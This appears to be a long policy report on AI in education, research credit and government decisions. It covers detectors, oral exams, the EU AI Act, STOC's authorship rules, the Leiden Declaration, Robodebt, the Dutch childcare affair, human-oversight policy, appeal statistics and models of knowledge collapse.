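| AI detector | The text does not resemble typical AI writing | Almost none, until someone disputes a result | Honest students whom the detector flags |

Oral exams provide the best evidence of understanding because the examiner can follow up a vague answer. They take less time than they appear to, since the examiner can give the mark on the spot instead of reading a script afterwards. Their weakness is inconsistency, because different students get different questions and an examiner may mistake confidence for knowledge. A fixed list of opening questions would help, as would a recording, which the student could also use in an appeal.

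AI could make oral exams much cheaper. In late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis of New York University had a voice AI examine 36 students for about $15 in total. Most of the students agreed that it tested their actual understanding, but most also found it more stressful than a written exam. Someone still needs to supervise the exam in person, because otherwise the student could get answers from a second AI.

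Supervised tests are easier to run consistently than oral exams, and universities already know how to give extra time to students who need it. The tests are less suited to skills that take days to show, such as planning an experiment. A university could give everyone a written test, then hold oral exams for a random tenth of students and for anyone whose test and coursework differ widely.

Detectors are the cheapest option but give the weakest evidence of what a student understands. They estimate whether AI wrote a text, not whether the student understands it. A student may use AI to polish the English of an argument they fully understand, or may put an AI's argument in their own words without understanding it.

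Even if a detector rarely flags honest work, many of its flags can be wrong when most students are honest. Suppose it catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 160 of them and eight honest ones. If AI wrote only 20, it flags 16 of them and about ten honest ones, so nearly two in five flags are wrong. Over a degree, a student who writes 30 honest essays has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

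A detector's false alarms may not be independent, because it can repeatedly mistake the same person's style for AI. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have since improved. In a 2025 comparison by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, the best commercial product rarely mistook human writing for AI, or AI writing for human, on longer passages. A good detector's result may therefore justify a conversation with the student, but it is a poor basis for punishment because the student has no way to show that it is wrong.

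### AI that grades and places students

Once AI marks the work as well as helping to produce it, a school can lose sight of what its students know. The EU's AI Act lists four uses of AI in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or which institution a student attends
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result decides what they study next
- assessing the level of education that a person should receive or can reach
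- monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests

The second item covers more than exam marking, so a tutoring program that measures a pupil's progress and chooses the next lesson may also be high-risk. The fourth clearly covers software that monitors students by webcam during an exam, but it is less clear whether it covers a detector that a lecturer runs on an essay written at home.

The Act exempts AI that does a narrow or preparatory task without materially influencing the decision. Software that adds up the marks a teacher has given would probably qualify. Systems that profile individuals never qualify, so the exemption doesn't cover many tools that predict how a student will perform. The Act also bans AI that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a school could not buy software that scores how attentive its pupils feel.

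Once the rules apply in December 2027, a state school that wants AI to mark mathematics tests and sort pupils into ability groups will need a product whose developer has assessed and documented it for this purpose. The school will have to follow the developer's instructions, choose trained staff to oversee the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell pupils and parents that AI is involved. As a public body, it will also have to assess the likely effect on pupils' fundamental rights before using the system. It may have to explain the AI's role to a pupil seriously affected by the placement.

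Teachers who paste essays into a general chatbot and ask for a grade may face the largest change. The chatbot's developer probably did not offer it for grading. An organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's legal duties, which few schools could fulfil. Schools will probably have to buy a specialised product or tell teachers to grade essays themselves.

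A compliant system can still mark unfairly, so schools need to test it on their own pupils' work. In a 2024 study by the testing organisation ETS, GPT-4o marked more than 13,000 essays by American students on a six-point scale. Its marks were on average 0.9 points lower than human markers', but about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. If a school added 0.9 to every mark to correct for the average, Asian American students' marks would still average about 0.2 points below human marks. GPT-4o is now old, but a newer model could have a similar pattern, which schools would find only by comparing groups.

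Placement also makes mistakes harder to discover. If the AI wrongly puts a pupil in a lower group, the pupil studies easier material and gets lower marks in later tests, which seems to confirm the decision. A school could check for this by moving a few borderline pupils up each term and seeing how they do.

### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

Researchers now have the same trouble with one another's papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. The organisers worry about talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions.

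They also worry about the growing number of submissions. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%, and those to the machine learning conference ICLR had tripled to 60,000. STOC's 99-member committee therefore adopted several experimental rules for its 2027 meeting.

Each person can be an author of at most five submissions. Authors must be human, give their names and post their papers publicly, which should discourage people from submitting unfinished drafts. Public posting also lets reviewers run AI on a paper without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, and authors must disclose any substantial use. At least one author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.

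The video is like an oral exam without questions. It probably shows that one author has learned the material well enough to present it, but a good speaker could prepare from an AI-written script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. Questioning each paper's authors for ten minutes, for the 400 strongest papers, would take the committee about 67 hours in total, or 40 minutes per member.

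The computer scientist Lance Fortnow supports much of the plan in his blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), but he worries about who will suffer from it. A student whose adviser works on many projects could lose a submission when the adviser reaches the limit of five. Authors who aren't native speakers of English may make a worse impression on video, and seeing the author could strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases. Researchers might also hold back early results, since public posting would let others extend them first.

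The later rules on videos add to the second worry. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", without considering its technical merits, although the committee had said that it would still evaluate the paper and not the video. The instructions exclude production quality, so a cheap microphone shouldn't matter, but an author's accent or nerves could still lead to a rejection. The committee could reduce that risk by having a second person watch the video before any such rejection.

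Despite the limit, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been even more without the rules, but there is no comparison group. A limit of five also does little to stop newcomers, since a thousand people could each send one AI-written paper without reaching it. If each paper's three reviewers watched its 25-minute video, they would spend about 2,080 hours in total, or 21 hours for each committee member. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, so many will probably serve mainly as a deterrent.

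### Hiring on three papers and a conversation

Universities have to decide whom to hire even while they are unsure what a paper shows about its author. A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones. The candidate would choose the three. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand this work, for example through a blackboard talk or a longer technical interview.

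Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, mildly recommends these guidelines to departments and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality first. Other sources of information about candidates are becoming less reliable. Once committees use AI disclosures to judge people, authors will write them to make a good impression. Recommendation letters were already too positive, and many now seem to be AI-generated.

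Limits like this are workable, because European institutions already use them. Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the UK's national evaluation of universities and the main German and Dutch research funders look at only a few publications per person. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. This gives researchers a reason to focus on their best work, since a fourth paper would not count.

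AI weakens that incentive. A candidate could produce 30 papers with AI, submit the best three, and look better than someone who spent the same time on three papers of their own. The interview is meant to catch this, but a clever candidate can study an AI's proof for a week and explain it well. They would understand the proof, but the committee still wouldn't know whether they could have thought of it or chosen the question, and it may care about both.

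The July 2026 cut-off also favours older candidates. Someone with 12 earlier papers can have the committee consider all of them, while a student who starts publishing in 2027 can never show more than three. This may be fair if the earlier papers are better evidence of ability, but it makes an already hard job market harder for beginners. Interviews also take time, so departments will probably test only a shortlist, and they will still need a way to choose it.

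### Who gets credit for a proof

Hiring depends on knowing who did what, and mathematicians have tried to clarify this by agreeing on what authorship means. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) hold that credit and responsibility belong to people and that authors should not give either to automated systems. They ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, and try to find the earlier work that an AI's answer relies on. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

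The declaration aims partly to protect younger researchers. If employers start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, people who can't afford the best systems or don't want to use them will be at a disadvantage. The declaration also objects to companies announcing results in press releases before anyone can examine them. According to Scientific American, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

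The mathematician Geordie Williamson signed the Leiden Declaration but commented that its rule allowing only human authors was already unrealistic. If an AI finds a proof and a person checks it, naming the person as sole author exaggerates what they did. The case for human responsibility is stronger than the case for giving only humans credit, because a person can correct an error, answer questions and lose their reputation. Journals could name a person who is responsible for the paper and state separately who or what found the main ideas.

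In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman warns that as AI produces more of the proofs that later work builds on, human work will disappear from reference lists even if everyone follows the citation rules. Mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly, but not the results behind those. Suppose a person proves a theorem, an AI uses it to prove a second, and someone else uses the second to prove a third. The third paper cites the AI's proof and not the person's. Earlier work also dropped out of reference lists when people wrote all the proofs, but the credit then went to later authors who were people with careers.

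The declaration is voluntary and has no penalties, so it depends on journals and employers to adopt its terms. STOC's requirement that all authors be human shows how a conference can enforce one of those terms.

### Whether solving problems was ever the goal

These rules stem from a disagreement about what research is for. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians normally give, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

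Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, nobody could settle a famous question without new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could teach them to students. An AI can deliver the answer without this process. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will leave less room for new ideas to develop, and that mathematicians will stop passing on their knowledge.

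The Turkish students showed a small version of this effect, solving more problems and learning less. But they were teenagers practising known methods, and the medallists offer no measurements. Researchers might study an AI's proof much more carefully than a student studies a chatbot's answer.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn a lot from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. As a child, Gowers failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but found a pattern in the differences between powers, and understood that topic better when it came up at school. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, still refused to sign the letter. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand. Gowers is closer to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and does not want the profession to call either attitude wrong.

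In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully digested, and that some proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. Building on computer-checked AI proofs would extend that habit. This is a good defence of using the results, but it doesn't explain how students will learn to judge which results matter.

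M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they blame the wrong party. Universities have counted papers for decades, so he finds it strange to complain when machines become extremely good at producing them. He regrets that 25 of the most influential people in mathematics did not use the occasion to demand a change in how the profession rewards its members.

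Some of that change could happen quickly. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a PhD student who needs to know what to work on, asks institutions to announce now which activities they will reward. A mathematics department that accepts the medallists' argument could state in its next job advertisement that it will count a clear explanation of an AI's proof as research. Someone would then be paid to do the explaining that OpenAI's 166 pages left undone, but the department would have to make sure that the candidate, not an AI, had written the explanation.

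## Approving, recording and appealing AI-assisted decisions in government

Someone who depends on state benefits can't switch to another benefits agency, as a mathematician who dislikes one journal's rules can switch to another journal. Governments also decide so many cases that one bad rule can harm hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops it. This happened in Australia and the Netherlands without any need for advanced AI, even though officials, lawyers, ombudsmen and judges all had chances to intervene.

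### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In 2015 the government began using a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. If they couldn't, the government demanded money back.

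Suppose a student earns $26,000 in half a year, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging the earnings over the whole year assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden $13,000. Austaxpolicy points out that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

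The Department of Human Services ran the payments and invented the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. A summary of the later public inquiry, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, shows that there were many chances to stop the scheme.

| Date | Who could have stopped it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | They advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law |
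| March 2015 | Cabinet's spending committee | It approved a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | The Ombudsman found that the scheme met legal requirements |
| March 2017 onwards | Appeals tribunal | Members ruled averaging unlawful, but Human Services carried on |
| August 2018 | Outside law firm | It sent Social Services critical draft advice, which nobody had finalised |
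| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | The government stopped relying on averages alone two months after this advice |

In 2014, Human Services' own staff found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those worked out by hand. Yet the proposal that reached Cabinet stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

Some officials concealed the problem deliberately. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people the inquiry had referred to it. It did not recommend prosecuting Withnell or Wilson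 because a criminal court could not use their key admissions.

The Ombudsman could have compelled the departments to produce documents and answer questions, but mostly relied on their cooperation. Its report gave great weight to an assurance from the head of Social Services, who had not checked whether the scheme was lawful. Ministers then used the report to defend the scheme.

The tribunal came closest to stopping Robodebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who heard appeals there, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. Lawyers at Human Services found no legal error in the ruling and did not appeal. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal would have moved the case to a higher tier, where decisions were public. First-tier rulings were private, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn that Carney had rejected it.

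The head of the department's appeals branch had not read the ruling. She told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is true, but the department needed a way to find the few that called a whole programme into question.

Human review did not make the scheme lawful either. In 2017 the government added a manual step before the system could use an average to calculate a debt, but staff were still applying an unlawful rule, so even perfectly careful work would have produced unlawful debts.

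### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands received childcare benefits in advance, and the tax authority later checked whether they were entitled to them. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why those applications had scored highly.

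The model influenced who came under suspicion, and a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm that followed. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, the authority could reclaim the entire year's benefit. Parents who had received €10,000 and couldn't document the last €200 of their share might have to repay all €10,000.

In March 2017 one of the authority's lawyers warned that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group that August. Neither intervention ended the practice. Parents also went to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

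Appeals failed in Australia because officials ignored a tribunal that had understood the law, and in the Netherlands because the highest court agreed with the officials. Dutch parents who really were missing a receipt needed a judge willing to ask whether losing a year's benefit was proportionate, since a fresh look at the facts would not have helped them.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

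Governments often respond to such risks by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and court rulings that took this approach. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

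Green's first finding is that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges depart from risk scores more readily, as in Kentucky, but often in ways that keep more people in jail.

The second finding is that human oversight makes bad tools look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to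 use a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentences.

Green acknowledges exceptions to the first finding. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, and people can do better when they record their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's output. But the second finding would hold even if reviewers were excellent, because a reviewer who catches every wrong match still can't decide whether the police should be using facial recognition.

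Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first check that the use is not one that society should ban outright, then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how well the tool has performed in tests. A tool that performed well could make routine decisions mostly by itself. If a decision needs judgement and the tool is unreliable, people would decide without it. In other cases, people would decide, and the agency could give them the tool only if research showed that it helped.

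The agency would also have to test any human review it planned, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do it. It would publish the results and a plan for monitoring. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal and answer public comments, as US agencies already do when they make regulations.

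### What approval would cost

A large agency can spare the staff time for this testing. If 40 benefits officers each reassessed 50 old claims, half with the tool and half without it, at ten minutes a claim, the work would take about 333 hours. Human Services had already run a simpler test in 2014 and knew that averaging gave the wrong figure. Under Green's proposal, it would have had to show that result to people outside the government. Officials might still have hidden it, but any social security lawyer could have spotted the problem from a public description of the formula.

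Delay is a more serious objection, because it does harm if the tool is better than current practice. If officers wrongly refuse 5,000 claims a year and a tool would wrongly refuse 3,000, each year spent on approval results in 2,000 more wrongful refusals. AI suppliers also replace their models within months, so an agency that needed a new public vote for each version would never have a current one. It might be better for the elected body to approve the tool's purpose, the test it must pass and the minimum score. The agency could then install, without another vote, any new version that passed the same test, but would need fresh approval to use the tool for anything else.

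Many elected bodies lack the expertise to judge a statistical evaluation. A small city could use a national audit office, which would examine the evidence and explain it to councillors. Even with expert help, democratic approval gives unpopular minorities weak protection. Ministers promoted Robodebt as part of a crackdown on people who claimed too much, and this may well have appealed to voters. People therefore still need courts that can strike down a popular scheme.

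### Canada's impact levels

Canada has tried a lighter procedure since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete a questionnaire about each new system before using it and to publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter rules for higher levels. The table describes the 2021 version of the rules, which Green examined.

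| Level | Expected effect on people | Who makes the final decision | Explanation of a refusal | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | The system may | General account of common results | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | The system may | If the person asks | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse | A person | With the decision | Head of the department |
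| IV | Very high, irreversible | A person | With the decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A scheme like Robodebt would probably have reached Level III, since a false debt can do lasting harm to someone with little money. A person would have had to make each final decision, but Robodebt shows that this achieves little when the rule is unlawful. The department that wanted the savings would also have approved the system, because approval moves outside the agency only at Level IV.

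The agency answers the questionnaire itself, which gives it some control over the result. Each level covers a quarter of the possible impact score, and an agency that reports enough safeguards can reduce its score by 15%. A system that scored 55% would fall from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Safeguards deserve some credit, but it would be safer to let them reduce the paperwork and still require a person to make the final decision.

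There is little evidence that agencies comply with the directive. In April 2024 the government's public list held fewer than 20 assessments, while a database compiled by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, contained about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government. Many tools make no decisions about individuals and others were older than the directive, so the gap does not prove that agencies broke the rules. But outsiders could not easily tell which tools were exempt and which agencies had failed to do the required assessments.

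A public register can narrow that gap by listing every system, including those that an agency considers exempt, with the reason for the exemption. Canada published a register of more than 400 AI systems in November 2025. A similar scheme in the UK had published only 33 records by January 2025. An entry is most useful if it gives the system's purpose, supplier, test results and date of last review, and names an official who can answer questions. Auditors could check the register against agencies' purchasing records to find systems that were left off.

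### Telling people and explaining the decision

A register helps journalists and researchers, but a person who loses a benefit is unlikely to search one. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in 2026 that people often don't know when AI was used in a decision about them, or that they can challenge the decision. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the committee wants a law that requires organisations to say when they are using AI and requires prior approval for high-risk systems.

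The committee also recommends an independent AI oversight body. People could take all their AI complaints to it, and it would have powers to investigate and punish organisations and to keep a public record of incidents. People currently face a confusing choice of where to complain. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it. The government may be slow to agree, because its focus seemed to the committee to have moved from AI safety to narrower security concerns.

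When an agency sends a decision, it should tell the person that AI was involved, how to object and by what date. The person also needs to know why the decision went against them. The EU's highest court has set out what must be explained when a decision is solely automated and has serious effects.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules simply by having an employee sign the rejection. In February 2025 the court considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear account of which personal data the company had used and how that data had led to the result.

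The court suggested that a company could explain to the customer how different data would have changed the outcome. Sending a complex formula would not be enough. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

An explanation of that kind would have exposed Robodebt quickly. A letter to the student could have said, "We divided your yearly income by 26. If you earned it all before you claimed, you owe nothing." Most recipients could have seen the flaw in that reasoning without a lawyer. Explaining a decision by a large language model is harder, because the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determined its answer. If an agency can't find out how its system reached a refusal, it could have an officer decide the case again and give their own reasons.

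### Appeals that can change the rule

The person hearing an appeal needs authority to re-examine the evidence, accept new evidence and replace the decision, because an appeal that only checks whether staff followed the procedure is worth little. They should also work outside the team whose decision they are reviewing, and preferably form a view before seeing the AI's answer. If the appeal is about a debt, collection should stop until it is decided, because a person who has to repay at once may give up before the hearing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the government not pursue disputed debts unless a law expressly allows it.

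Carney could do all this for the person whose appeal he was hearing, but he had no power to stop the scheme. To connect individual cases to the rule behind them, the commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings, and that both departments have a system for alerting their leaders to such rulings. It also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the rules that automated systems follow, and a public body to audit those systems.

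These measures would be stronger with a deadline. An agency could promise that if a tribunal finds its method unlawful, it will either appeal within 28 days or suspend the method for everyone. Under that rule, Human Services would have had to choose by early April 2017, more than two and a half years before the government abandoned averaging. The agency should set similar limits for error rates, and name an official outside the programme who can switch the system off. When it withdraws a system, it also has to find and repay the people harmed, without waiting for each one to complain.

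### When few appeals are a bad sign

Wrong decisions can draw few appeals, so it is unsafe for agencies to cite a low number of appeals as evidence that their decisions are good, as they often do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found 431 tribunal cases in which members were not satisfied with a debt based on averaging, and 114 in which they accepted averaging, The Canberra Times reports. The total of 545 is roughly one case for every 700 people from whom the scheme wrongly took money.

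The tribunal rejected averaging in 79% of those cases, but that figure doesn't measure how many debts were wrong overall. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate an overestimate. An agency can also lower the rate by conceding cases before a hearing. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in February 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt five days later, and the government then tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both her case and the next.

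Two imaginary agencies show how misleading the numbers can be. Each refuses 10,000 claims a year, receives 100 appeals and loses 40 of them.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 2,000 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 80% | 2% |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 40 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody challenges | 10 | 1,960 |

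Appeal statistics are an unreliable measure of how many mistakes an agency makes, because they also depend on whether people know how to appeal. An agency that makes few mistakes and tells people clearly how to object could have the same appeal statistics as one that makes 40 times as many, if hardly anyone wronged by the second agency knows what to do.

Each agency could check for mistakes by asking an independent officer to reopen 200 refusals that nobody appealed. The officer would probably find no mistakes at Agency A and about 40 at Agency B. The agencies could also phone some of the people they had refused and ask whether they knew they could appeal. If Agency B then improved its letters, its appeals would rise sharply, so its managers should explain to ministers beforehand that the increase would be a good sign.

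## Protecting shared knowledge and independent opinions

Even an agency that audited its refusals and heard every appeal would miss some harms, because they can arise when no single decision is wrong. A few years ago, a software engineer with a rare bug might have asked on a public forum, where the next person with the same bug would have found the answer. Now the engineer can get a fix from AI in minutes, but the answer isn't added to the forum. Variety of opinion can shrink in a similar way. If every firm screens applicants with the same good software, each may choose better than before while all of them overlook the same people.

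There are signs of the first loss on Stack Overflow, the main public forum for programmers. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026; not Lovett's paper of the same name) cites a study which found that the number of questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers may just have moved to private chats and company wikis, but the public can't read those.

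### How good advice can drain a common stock

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how such a loss could lead to further loss. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. The two are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The model assumes an extreme form of this, in which context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

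A doctor who puzzles over a patient's case learns about that patient, which is the doctor's reward for the effort. The same work also adds a little to shared knowledge of the disease, which mostly benefits other doctors. When AI gives accurate advice on the case, the doctor can sensibly put in less effort, and so contributes less to that shared knowledge.

Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge and Y the precision of one person's knowledge of their own case. The function G converts a precision into the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful. It is 0 when precision is 0, 68% when precision is 1 and 95% when precision is 4. In the simplest version of the model, a person who makes effort e receives

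payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort, where Y = y + ke + τ.

Here y is what the person already knew, k is how much they learn about the case per unit of effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. A higher X raises the reward for effort because it multiplies the value of knowing the case. A higher τ lowers that reward because extra precision adds little once Y is high.

General knowledge changes from one generation to the next according to

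1/X(next) = 1/(X + cNe) + d.

N is the number of people who pool what they learn, c is how much a unit of effort adds to the pool, and d is how fast the world changes, for example because new diseases appear.

Suppose X is 4, effort adds 1 to it, and d is 0.05. Then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the next generation's X is the reciprocal of that, which is 4 again. X stays at 4 because people replace exactly what they lose. Now suppose people halve their effort when AI arrives, so it adds only 0.5. If effort fell no further, X would settle at about 2.9.

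Suppose also that the advice raises Y from 1 to 2. The chance of a good decision rises from 65% to 80%, then falls to 77% as general knowledge declines. Everyone is still better off than before AI, and people looking at their own results would see little to worry about.

But effort does fall further, because a smaller X makes it less rewarding. How far depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When X is close to zero, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter, and people's actual effort falls by less than this only if the elasticity is below 4. If the elasticity is 2, for example, their effort falls only by half, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge declines to zero.

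| Elasticity of effort | Precision of AI advice | Where general knowledge ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | A single positive level, lower if the AI is more precise |
| Above 4 | Below the collapse threshold | A high level if it starts above a tipping point, otherwise zero |
| Above 4 | Above the collapse threshold | Zero, wherever it starts |

If the AI's precision is held fixed, better pooling (a larger N) always helps. It makes the same effort more useful to everyone, and the extra general knowledge encourages people to make more effort. It also lowers the tipping point and raises the collapse threshold. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of pooling. But if AI suppliers train on the open repositories, their advice also improves, and the gain is no longer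 guaranteed.

### Making AI less precise on purpose

In the model, very precise AI advice eventually makes people worse off, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator that adds random noise to it. If general knowledge had fallen below the tipping point, the regulator would first block the advice, so that people had to learn for themselves. Once knowledge had recovered, it would allow advice again, but only up to the precision that benefits people most. The ban would come too late if knowledge had fallen so far that it would vanish even without AI.

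It would be very hard to set this policy at the right level. In the model, when the elasticity is above 4 and the pool of people is very large, the best precision is more than 80% of the collapse threshold. A regulator that overestimated the threshold by a quarter could therefore cause the collapse it was trying to prevent. Kallel and El Louadi also consider the policy politically infeasible. A hospital, for example, would have to tell today's patients that it had made their diagnoses worse for the sake of future patients.

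### People who keep learning anyway

The people in the model are identical and live for one period, so nobody grows old or teaches. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this omits the people who would prevent a collapse. Anthropologists have found that women past childbearing age helped younger relatives survive. Professions similarly have senior members who work for the sake of their students and their reputation, and who keep working even when AI can handle the next case.

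Robbins is right that any steady contribution of this kind keeps general knowledge above zero. But a small contribution might leave very little of it, and a profession that has stopped training beginners will eventually run out of senior members.

The elasticity of effort is a bigger uncertainty because the paper does not estimate it, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by about a third. That seems too high for doctors, whose licences require years of training whatever AI can do. It is more believable for programmers deciding whether to answer a stranger's question. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they find, and then the central mechanism would fail. Erosion is a safer prediction than collapse because it occurs in the model at any elasticity.

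People can also go back to learning for themselves when a copied answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI, which tracks the population's average. The simulation reproduced Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off in the long run because too few people learn anything new. The paradox disappeared when people responded to failed answers in this way. In a real institution, people can do this only if they find out that the answer failed.

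### AI that discovers things itself

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That looks odd at the end of 2026, a year in which AI solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension where AI produces synthetic data, which adds a fixed amount, s, to general knowledge in each generation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + cNe + s) + d.

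In the earlier example, an s of 0.5 would make up for the halved effort and return X to 4. General knowledge can no longer reach zero, although more precise advice still reduces it.

The value of s should be largest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. No similar check can establish whether a new drug harms elderly patients, so somebody has to observe the patients. The discoveries of 2026 therefore overturn the basic assumption for mathematics, but they provide much less evidence about medicine or social security.

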